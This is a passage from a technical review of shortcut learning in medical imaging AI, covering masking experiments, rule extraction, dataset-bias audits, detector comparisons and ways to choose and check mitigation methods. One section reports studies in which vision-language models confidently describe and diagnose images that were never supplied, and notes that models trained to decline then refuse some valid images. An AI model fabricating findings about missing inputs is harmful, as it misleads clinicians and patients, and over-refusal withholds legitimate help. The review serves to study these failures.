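An independent test requires changing the image and checking how the prediction responds. A tester could keep a patient's lungs and replace everything around them with the background of an image that has a different diagnosis. If the network uses only the lungs, its prediction should hardly change. Batchuluun and colleagues announce a test that alters the background and preserves the lungs, but their results include only rotations and heatmap measurements.

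Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, came closer by hiding the whole clinically relevant region. Using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and five labels, they trained one set of DenseNet-121 networks on full images. They trained others on images with the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle that also covered most of the area between them, and two further sets on the lungs alone, again cut out by outline or by rectangle.

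Networks trained and tested with the rectangle in place still reached AUROCs of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray projection reached 0.72 and 0.60, so those three variables don't fully account for the result. A radiology resident who examined films with the lungs hidden found 2 of 35 cases of disease. One was an enlarged heart, which the outline mask had left visible.

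These networks were trained on films without lungs, so their scores show only that the background contains information about the label. The networks trained on whole films are better evidence of whether an ordinary network uses that information. For all five labels, they did better on films without lungs than on films showing only the lungs. With the lungs cut out along their outline, they were near or below chance for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia.

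Some of that failure can be explained without shortcut learning. An outline mask may remove fluid that collects around the lung, and the networks had never seen a pair of lungs on a black background. Performance rose considerably when the visible area was a rectangle. The results on films from the NIH are harder to explain this way. Networks trained with a rectangle covering the lungs scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on those films, so most of what they had learned from the background was specific to PadChest. Networks trained on whole films scored 0.56 to 0.72.

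Hiding a region of an image can't show which feature inside it a network uses. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors compare the optic disc with the cup at its centre. The networks were close to chance with the disc hidden (AUROC 0.58 and 0.44) and reached 0.78 with only the disc visible, as expected if they used the right evidence. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible region in the images of one class only, the AUROC rose to 1.0. The networks were responding to the size of the region, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. A heatmap would highlight the disc whichever feature the network used.

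### Rules in words, before and after a correction

A rule can name the feature a model uses, while a heatmap only shows where it is. In *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) extract such rules from a trained network. They first train a small model to predict named concepts from the network's representation, much as a concept activation vector does for a concept such as a plaster. Several "experts" then each learn logical rules that reproduce the network's predictions for some of the images, and another network handles the images that no expert covers.

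To deal with a shortcut, they extract the rules, look for concepts that don't belong, retrain the network with layers that subtract the effect of those concepts, and extract the rules again. They showed this only on the Waterbirds photographs. Before the correction, the rule for a water bird that the network had mistaken for a land bird contained the concept "forest", and afterwards the rules contained no background concepts.

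| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Corrected network | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Rules from the corrected network, with the leftover network | 90.2% | 92.1% |

Removing the shortcut lowered average accuracy by two points, and replacing the network with rules lowered it by almost five more. The bottom row can't be quite right, because its average accuracy is lower than its worst-group accuracy. The two figures may come from different selections of images.

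The absence of background concepts from the rules does not prove that the network stopped using them. Ghosh and colleagues admit a concept into the rules only if the small model predicts it with at least 70% accuracy. After the correction, the background concepts fell below that threshold, so the rules could not have included them even if the network still used some of the remaining background information. The rise in worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 94.4% is stronger evidence that the correction worked.

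For medical images, Ghosh and colleagues report only how much the rules reduce performance, with no shortcut removed. AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.92 on one set of skin lesions, from 0.85 to 0.82 on another, and from 0.91 to 0.86 for effusion on chest X-rays. They describe this as not hurting performance, which understates the drop, but models built around concepts from the start did much worse on effusion, at 0.76 to 0.79.

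### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Vision-language models explain themselves in ordinary prose, the easiest kind of explanation to follow. In the preprint *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would produce such prose without an image. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and gave them to models without the images. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". They counted a response as a mirage if the model described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing.

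When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images that had not been supplied, every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind that testers often add, the rate for most models was 90% to 100%. They also asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image. "Normal" was a common answer, but diseases together were more common, and they included heart attacks and melanomas that would call for urgent action. If an upload fails in a hospital, a doctor might therefore get a detailed report on a scan that the model never received.

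The models also answered many test questions correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and report average ratios of 70% to 80% across four models and six benchmarks. Lucky guesses raise this ratio. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss is right about half the time, so it would "retain" 71% of the accuracy of a model that scores 70%. Two of the medical benchmarks have five answer options, so guessing would score about 20%, and the last column of the table subtracts those 20 points from both scores.

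| Model | Benchmark | With images | Without images | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MicroVQA | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MedXpertQA | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MedXpertQA | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

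The effect remains after the subtraction but is smaller, especially for Gemini-3-Pro. On MicroVQA, that model scored 32.1% without the images and gained 36.7 points with them, which contradicts the preprint's claim that every model scored more without the images than it gained from them.

In ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, the wording of the questions acts as a shortcut. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on the benchmark's questions and answers, with every image removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed the leading image-and-text models, and it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison is unfair because the model was trained on over half a million questions from the same source, but the result shows that the answers can be predicted from the text. The model also generated explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from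 the reference ones. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They suggest that answering as if it had the image and openly guessing engage different mechanisms, but acknowledge that this is an inference.

One proposal is to clean a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. Three models guessing at random among five options would together remove 49%. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images on the remaining MicroVQA questions, which is below chance, perhaps because the deletions left mainly questions whose wording favours a wrong answer.

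A model that produces a mirage when it has no image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which compares answers with and without the image, therefore treats the result only as a proxy. Swapping the image is a more direct test. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced each film with one that had the opposite label. One model answered "yes" whatever the film showed, and another changed its answers without following the label. Four systems did use the image, but they repeated about half of their correct answers after the swap, when those answers were wrong.

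Training can reduce mirages. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), researchers trained ten base models to refuse when the image was blank or wrong. The mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, and the remaining mirages occurred when the image was wrong but of the right kind. However, the models also refused to answer about some valid images, which resembles over-suppression.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the FDA's paper lists hallucinations that seem entirely credible among the risks and proposes evaluating devices first on benchmarks and then through clinical confirmation. A device could do well on the benchmarks by reading only the questions, without the testers noticing, unless they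 also withhold or swap the images.

### Whether suppressing simple features makes a model harder to check

Simple features are often the easiest to explain. A radiologist can quickly confirm a large effusion or see that a network has relied on a pacemaker. If mitigation pushes a network away from such features and towards faint patterns spread over the film, the network may stay accurate while its explanations become useless. On this view, a method that suppresses whatever is easy to learn removes the part of the model's reasoning that people could verify, as well as the signs of obvious disease.

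None of these studies tested this argument directly by measuring how well clinicians could check the same model before and after mitigation, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Sourget and colleagues found that heatmaps clearly showed the use of pacemakers, but on films without lungs they highlighted patches near the edge for no apparent reason. They add that heatmaps of single images may miss a cue such as scanner noise. This supports the argument, because if mitigation removed only the shortcuts that heatmaps can show, the network's reliance on the remaining ones would be harder to detect.

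Ghosh and colleagues provide evidence against this, since they could still describe about nine in ten Waterbirds photographs with rules after removing the backgrounds. However, parts of a bird have names, and the textures that distinguish one lung disease from another may not. When Friedrich and colleagues trained a network to ignore coloured patches on skin photographs, its heatmaps showed that it relied on the dark corners of the images, another shortcut that anyone can see. Patterns that are simple for a network, such as faint noise, are also not always simple for a person.

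A direct test would compare two versions of a network with equal accuracy, one trained in the standard way and one trained with mitigation. Clinicians would see each version's predictions and explanations and say which predictions they distrusted. Researchers would then test both versions on altered images, such as films with the drain or the effusion edited out, to determine which features each had used. If clinicians caught fewer of the mitigated network's errors, the trade-off would be real, and its size would probably depend on whether the method had suppressed the drain or the effusion.

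## How a mitigation method is chosen for a diagnostic model

Every mitigation method works under some conditions but impairs a model's use of real signs of disease under others, so a developer has to choose one that suits the data and the model. Before comparing methods, the developer needs to know which cues the model could misuse, whether it does, and whether clinicians regard those cues as part of the disease. After choosing a method, the developer decides how to tune it and how to check that the model still uses the real signs.

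### Finding candidate shortcuts in a dataset

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a procedure from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that searches a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. G-AUDIT starts from a table of recorded attributes, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, and gives each attribute two scores.

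- Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. The formula is H(Y) − H(Y | A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute A.
- Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. The program trains a small network to predict the attribute, then calculates how much its predictions reveal about the true values.

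An attribute can work as a shortcut only if the model can detect it and it is related to the diagnosis.

Utility is 0 for an attribute unrelated to the diagnosis and 1 for one that determines it, but the values in between are easy to misread. Suppose half the lesions are malignant and half the photographs have some attribute. If the attribute matches the diagnosis in 63% of cases, its utility is only about 0.05. Utility rises to 0.19 at 75% and 0.71 at 95%.

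Even if an attribute isn't detectable in the images, a network might predict it from the disease. If most of the melanomas came from one year, a network that recognised melanoma could predict the year without detecting anything about the camera. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate predictors on the malignant and the benign images, so that the diagnosis doesn't help predict the attribute. They don't split the data by label when the label depends on the data rather than the reverse, as when a model predicts death from a patient's records. Among patients who died, for example, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, so wounds and disease would appear related even if they were unrelated among patients in general.

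They applied the procedure to the skin photographs of ISIC 2019, with the diagnoses reduced to malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest scores describe the photograph, not the patient. The program had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the networks must have recognised the original size from other traces in the picture. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that size and year are proxies for the camera or the clinic. The utility of zero in the bottom row means that skin colour doesn't help predict malignancy in these data, but a model may still work better on some skin colours than others.

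To translate utility into a possible loss of performance, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial mark to the images and control how often it matches the diagnosis. They train a network on these images, then compare its AUROC on test images with the same correlation and on test images where the mark always indicates the wrong diagnosis. The AUROC fell by about 0.2 for a mark as useful as the year or the image size. This is close to a worst case because the mark is perfectly visible and always misleading in the second test.

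The procedure can only rank attributes that somebody has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would detect cues such as chest drains automatically, but it would first need a record of which patients had a drain. A radiologist had to create that record for the NIH films. The ISIC attributes they tested did not include plasters. The method can be very sensitive to recorded attributes. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version, reports that this version reliably identified inserted artefacts that people could barely see.

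*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) presents a method for finding possible shortcuts in images. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The method finds features in this compressed version that correlate with the label, and a person decides which of them are shortcuts.

### When detectors disagree

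A hospital that buys a finished encoder may have to audit the encoder's representations instead of its training data. *ShortKit-ML* is a software package for this, with more than 20 detection methods. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them on chest X-ray encoders, seven on CheXpert and four on MIMIC-CXR, an X-ray collection from Boston. Some methods are probes, which train a small classifier to predict an attribute from the representation. Others look for clusters of patients, compare predictions between groups or track how training proceeds.

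Three of the methods are unreliable, because they reported a shortcut every time they were tested on artificial data that had none. The table gives the number of methods that detected each attribute in the X-ray representations, with and without those three.

| Collection | Attribute | All 13 methods | Without the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 of 10 |
| CheXpert | Age and race | 6–7 | 3–4 of 10 |
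| MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 5–6 | 2–3 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Age and race | 5 | 2 of 10 |

Probes detected sex but missed race, while clustering and some fairness measures flagged both. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the encoders represent sex along a simple direction and race more weakly across many directions. If so, disagreement between detectors is evidence about how a representation is organised, and a developer who used only probes could wrongly conclude that a model contained no information about race.

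The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Five methods raised most of the alarms on the X-rays, but three of them always raise alarms, and a fourth did so on every artificial dataset with 512 numbers per image, fewer than the 768 used by at least one of the X-ray encoders. The remaining evidence comes mainly from the clustering method. The detection patterns for age and race were also identical for every encoder, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to yes-or-no thresholds that hide real differences. Other researchers have found that networks can recognise race from X-rays, but these results don't establish why the probes missed it.

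Requiring a minimum number of detection methods to agree can miss a potential shortcut. On the artificial data, a threshold of 7 out of 12 methods eliminated the false alarms. On MIMIC-CXR, a probe identified sex from one encoder with an F1 score of 0.99, but only 6 of the 13 methods raised an alarm. A developer who required seven to agree would have dismissed an attribute that any classification head could easily use. It seems better to first check each detector on data without a shortcut, then investigate any alarm from a detector that passed.

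### Measuring how much a model relies on a cue

Cajas and colleagues stress that an encoded attribute may have no effect on the diagnosis. A developer can test for an effect by changing the cue in an image and checking whether the prediction changes.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses an image generator to add a shortcut cue to images without it and remove it from images with it, while the diagnosis is meant to stay the same. A large difference in the diagnostic model's confidence between the two versions indicates shortcut learning. To validate the test, the researchers built three training sets in which the cue was increasingly correlated with the label. If the test works, adding or removing the cue should have a larger effect on networks trained on the sets with stronger correlations.

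Differences in confidence are hard to compare between patients, so it helps to convert confidence to odds. In Kina and Petersen's training data, the odds of a pneumothorax were 3 for patients with a drain and 1/3 for those without one. If a network has learned exactly these base rates, adding a drain should multiply a patient's odds by 9, provided the evidence from the lung stays the same.

| Score without a drain | Score after adding a drain | Difference |
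|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The network relies on the drain equally in all three rows, but the difference in confidence ranges from 0.07 to 0.50. A test on healthy patients with very low scores could therefore make a serious shortcut look harmless. A factor close to 1 would mean that the network ignores the drain, and a factor between 1 and 9 would mean that it relies on the drain less than the training data would justify.

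The test needs a control because the image editor may change more than the cue. RoentMod, for example, enlarged the heart in X-rays where it was supposed to add only another finding. The developer can run the same editor on the same images without changing the cue, then subtract any effect this has. It also helps to test both adding and removing a cue such as a drain, since the two edits leave different traces in the image.

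Without an editor, a developer can compare test images with and without the cue, as Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did with drains. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a skin cancer model that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians had marked the skin. But these comparisons involve different patients, who may differ in ways other than the cue.

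### Sign, risk factor or artefact

After finding that a model relies on a feature, developers still need to decide whether it should. Drenkow and colleagues say that a feature with high utility and detectability is useful, rather than a shortcut, if it is causally relevant to the task, and that judging causal relevance takes domain expertise. Clinicians can sort the candidate features into three categories, each with a different consequence for the developer.

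- **A sign** results from the disease, as a pleural effusion does. The developer should keep it and test later that the mitigation has not weakened it.
- **A risk factor**, such as age, makes the disease more likely without showing that it is present. Whether to keep it depends on whether the model estimates risk or reports what is visible in the image.
- **An artefact** comes from equipment, record-keeping or treatment. The developer should suppress it.

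The category can depend on how the hospital will use the model. Drenkow and colleagues also audited the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, used to predict death. The most detectable attributes included a missing temperature reading, ventilator use and drugs such as norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure. Being on a ventilator is good evidence that a patient is very ill, so a model that forecasts deaths in the same unit could reasonably use it. If doctors want the model to help them decide whom to ventilate, the same feature only reflects a decision they have already made. A missing temperature may have more to do with how busy the nurses were than with the patient's condition.

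The Jerusalem Post describes a dataset from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic specialised in cancer and often put a ruler in the picture. Its patients were more likely to have cancer, so the camera and the ruler were informative in that dataset, but they carry no information when someone photographs a mole with a smartphone. Clinicians can therefore ask whether a feature would mean the same thing with the patients and equipment the hospital wants the model for.

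The developer should record these decisions before trying any methods. Otherwise, they may be tempted to reclassify a feature as legitimate because removing it lowers the score.

### Matching a method to the constraints

Once clinicians have identified an artefact, practical constraints rule out many mitigation methods. The table lists what each family of methods needs and how it is most likely to impair the model's use of real signs of disease.

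| Method family | Labels needed | Retrain the encoder? | Clean or balanced subset? | Cue known at time of use? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the images | Location of the cue, or a program that finds it | Usually | No | No, but every new image needs cleaning | Deletes disease under or near the cue |
| Rebalancing or reweighting by cue | Cue on every training image | Usually | No, but some misaligned cases | No | A few unusual patients sway the result |
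| Discounting easy features | None for training, but usually some for tuning | Yes | No | No | Weakens signs of obvious disease |
| Penalising unlisted features | Experts' list of signs | Usually | No | No | Weakens signs missing from the list |
| Removing the cue from the representation | Cue on training images | Yes | No | No | Removes signs that also predict the cue |
| Deleting a direction or units | Cue on a small set of images | No | No | No | Removes signs that overlap with the cue |
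| Retraining the head | Cue and diagnosis on a subset | No | Yes, balanced | No | Can't recover signs the encoder lacks |
| Distilling from a clean teacher | Enough to keep the cue out of the clean set | Yes | Yes, clean | No | Suppresses signs missing from the clean set |
| Matching scores between groups | Cue on training images | No | No | No | Can distort real differences in severity |
| Recalibrating by group | Cue on validation images | No | No | Yes | Scores no longer match the actual risk |

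If the shortcut is unknown, the only options are methods that discount easy features, methods that penalise features not on a specified list, and cleaning programs that find cues automatically. These options put more clinically relevant signal at risk than methods that target a known shortcut, so it is usually worth trying to identify the cue first.

Rebalancing is a sensible starting point when the developer knows the shortcut cue, has labels for it and can retrain the whole network. It was fast and did nearly as well as the best method in Müller and Berens's X-ray experiments, so a more complicated method is worth using only if it outperforms rebalancing.

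A frozen encoder leaves fewer options. Recalibration by group still works, but it requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen's score-matching penalty needs drain labels only during training. It compares the average score of ill patients with drains to that of ill patients without them, does the same for healthy patients, and penalises both differences. A small training batch may contain no patients with a rare combination of diagnosis and drain status, so the DCSM version stores the latest scores of all the training patients and calculates the averages from those.

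By contrast, the developer of a skin cancer app might have a finished model, no way to retrain it, and 50 photographs with plasters. Deleting the units that respond to plasters suits this case, but 50 photographs are probably too few to retrain the model's head.

### Cleaning the images first

Removing the cue from the images before training works with any network, and people can inspect the cleaned images to see what was removed. But careless removal can create a new shortcut. If a marker appears only on films with pneumonia and a program covers it with a black square, the square will also appear only on those films, and a network can use it as it would have used the marker.

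*SilverLining* (2026) avoids this by applying the same pattern of corrections to every class. These corrections cover both visible objects, such as left and right markers, and scanner noise. It corrects the noise in the frequency domain, which represents an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. On medical images in which the shortcuts pointed to the wrong diagnosis, it reached an AUROC of 0.94. On chest X-rays from other institutions, it raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.77. According to the *Supplementary Material for SilverLining* (2026), the whole process, including training, took about 18 minutes for 10,000 small X-ray images on one graphics processor.

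Applying the same correction to every image prevents a covered square from revealing which films had a marker, but it may increase the risk of removing real signs of disease. If a program covers the same corner of every film, it also hides any disease in that corner, even in patients who never had a marker there. Filtering out a band of fine detail to remove scanner noise could also blur the faint line of a small pneumothorax. Either loss would barely change an AUROC averaged over all patients.

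Some programs replace an artefact with plausible tissue instead of a black square. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) reviews 18 studies of this method, covering 12 kinds of artefact. Its listed results include structural similarity and average pixel error, which measure how closely the repaired image resembles a reference image. These measures offer weak protection against diagnostic errors. If a repair erased a lung nodule that covered 0.2% of a film and changed each of its pixels by a fifth of the brightness range, the average error would rise by only 0.0004 of that range.

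*MRI Banding Removal via Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a way to remove stripes from MRI scans and acknowledges that removal might hide fine anatomical detail useful for diagnosis. A generator trained mostly on healthy tissue may fill a gap with healthy tissue even if a lesion was there. A developer can test for this by placing an artificial marker over known lesions, running the cleaning program and asking a radiologist to look for the lesions.

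### How the selection score decides the winner

Most methods have a setting for how strongly they suppress the cue, and developers usually train many versions and keep the one with the best score. With one AUROC for aligned cases and another for misaligned cases, they have to combine the two somehow. The usual options belong to one family, the power means:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((aᵖ + bᵖ)/2)<sup>1/p</sup>

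Here a and b are the two AUROCs. A lower p gives more weight to the worse AUROC. Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the smaller AUROC. The table applies the two means and the minimum to Kina and Petersen's results.

| Model | Aligned | Misaligned | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
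| DenseNet on CheXpert, standard training | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| DenseNet on SIIM-ACR, standard training | 0.991 | 0.496 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet on SIIM-ACR, score matching (DCSM) | 0.873 | 0.613 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MedSigLIP on CheXpert, standard training | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| MedSigLIP on CheXpert, retrained head (DFR) | 0.731 | 0.630 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

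The first network has a respectable arithmetic mean of 0.61, although it usually ranks a patient with an untreated pneumothorax below a healthy patient with a drain. On SIIM-ACR, score matching is clearly better than standard training by the harmonic mean, but the two are indistinguishable by the arithmetic mean. For MedSigLIP, standard training is better by both means, but the retrained head is better by the minimum because it gained 0.06 on misaligned cases, despite losing 0.16 on aligned ones.

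Kina and Petersen chose the harmonic mean because it penalises gains in one group at the other's expense but, unlike the minimum, still uses all the data. This is a reasonable compromise, but neither AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients without drains against one another. A setting that made the model worse at recognising a collapsed lung in these patients could therefore still be chosen. A developer can prevent this by also calculating the AUROC among patients without drains and rejecting any setting that lowers it.

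The best score for selection also depends on whether the model is recalibrated afterwards. With MedSigLIP and standard training, Kina and Petersen chose the stopping point either by the ordinary training loss or by the harmonic mean. Before recalibration, the resulting harmonic means were almost the same, at 0.694 and 0.696. After recalibration, selecting by the ordinary loss gave the better result, 0.811 compared with 0.762. Recalibration corrects the base rates by itself, and probably works best on a model whose scores are already accurate. With MedImageInsight, the choice made practically no difference.

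### Why a biased validation set selects the shortcut

Developers often set aside part of the training data for validation, so the validation set has the same correlation between cue and disease. Relying on the cue therefore raises a model's overall AUROC, which compares patients who have the disease with patients who don't. In most of these comparisons, the cue matches the disease status of both patients.

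If 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy patients have a drain, then in a random pair of one ill and one healthy patient, the chance that only the ill one has a drain is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The chance that only the healthy one has a drain is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. In the remaining 38% of pairs, both have a drain or neither does. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for these three kinds of pair, weighted by how common they are.

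The next table compares a network that uses the drain with one that ignores it. The first network's AUROCs on aligned and misaligned pairs are those of Kina and Petersen's DenseNet. The AUROC of 0.77 for all the other pairs is an assumption that makes the two networks equally good at recognising a collapsed lung.

| Network | Aligned pairs | Misaligned pairs | Same drain status | Overall, biased validation set | Overall, balanced set |
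|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the drain | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Ignores the drain | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The network with the shortcut scores 0.09 higher than the other network on the biased validation set and 0.08 lower on the balanced set. If the developer were tuning the strength of a mitigation method, the weakest setting would score best on the biased set. With a 95% correlation, misaligned pairs make up only one in 400 comparisons, so even a complete failure on them would barely change the score.

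A biased validation set is usable if it has labels for the cue. Kina and Petersen used validation data with the same correlation as their training data, but they calculated the AUROCs for aligned and misaligned cases separately and weighted them equally. About 144 of the 577 films in their CheXpert validation set were misaligned. If the correlation had been 95%, about 29 would have been misaligned, and the score would have depended heavily on a few patients.

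### Testing for over-suppression

A good selection score doesn't prove that the network still uses the real signs of disease. The first check is its performance on images without the cue. The obvious comparison is with the uncorrected network. A stricter one, as with chest drains, is with a network trained on the same number of images in which the cue and the disease are uncorrelated.

The developer should then break the results down by severity and subtype. In the following invented example, all the patients have a pneumothorax and none has a drain. A method that suppresses easy features has changed which of these patients a network finds.

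| Size of the pneumothorax | Patients | Found before mitigation | Found after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 | 38 (95%) | 32 (80%) |
| Small | 160 | 80 (50%) | 96 (60%) |
| All | 200 | 118 (59%) | 128 (64%) |

The network now finds more patients overall, but it misses eight of those with large collapses instead of two, and these patients are the most likely to need urgent treatment. For a fair comparison, both versions should use thresholds that give the same false-alarm rate, because mitigation can shift all the scores up or down.

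Such a table is less conclusive when its subgroups are small. If a network detects all of 30 large effusions, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is still about 10%. Developers may have to collect extra cases of the presentations that the method is most likely to make the network miss. For a method that deletes a direction from the network's internal representation, these include lesions that resemble the artefact.

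The image editor from the earlier step can also be used to test how the network responds to real signs of disease. If adding a large effusion multiplied the predicted odds of disease by 50 before mitigation and by 5 afterwards, the network has become much less sensitive to the effusion. This test needs fewer cases because it compares two versions of the same patient's image, but its reliability depends on how realistic the edits are.

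The same edits should cover every candidate cue on the original list, including those the method didn't target. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found, using everyday photographs, that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. A skin cancer model that no longer uses plasters may rely more on rulers.

Finally, the model needs to be tested at hospitals that contributed no data to its training or tuning, because corrections may not carry over to new sites, as Yang and colleagues found for fairness. Severity and subtype also matter in this test, because patients at an outside hospital may have more advanced disease, which would raise the AUROC and could hide a loss on subtle cases.

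*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a 2024 scoping review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, considered 173 papers published since 2010 and analysed 37 in detail. The "Clever Hans effect" is another name for shortcut learning, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The review sorted mitigation methods into three groups: manipulating the data, separating or suppressing features, and using domain knowledge. It concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. Tests for over-suppression must be rarer still, since developers who haven't looked for a shortcut have no mitigation to check.
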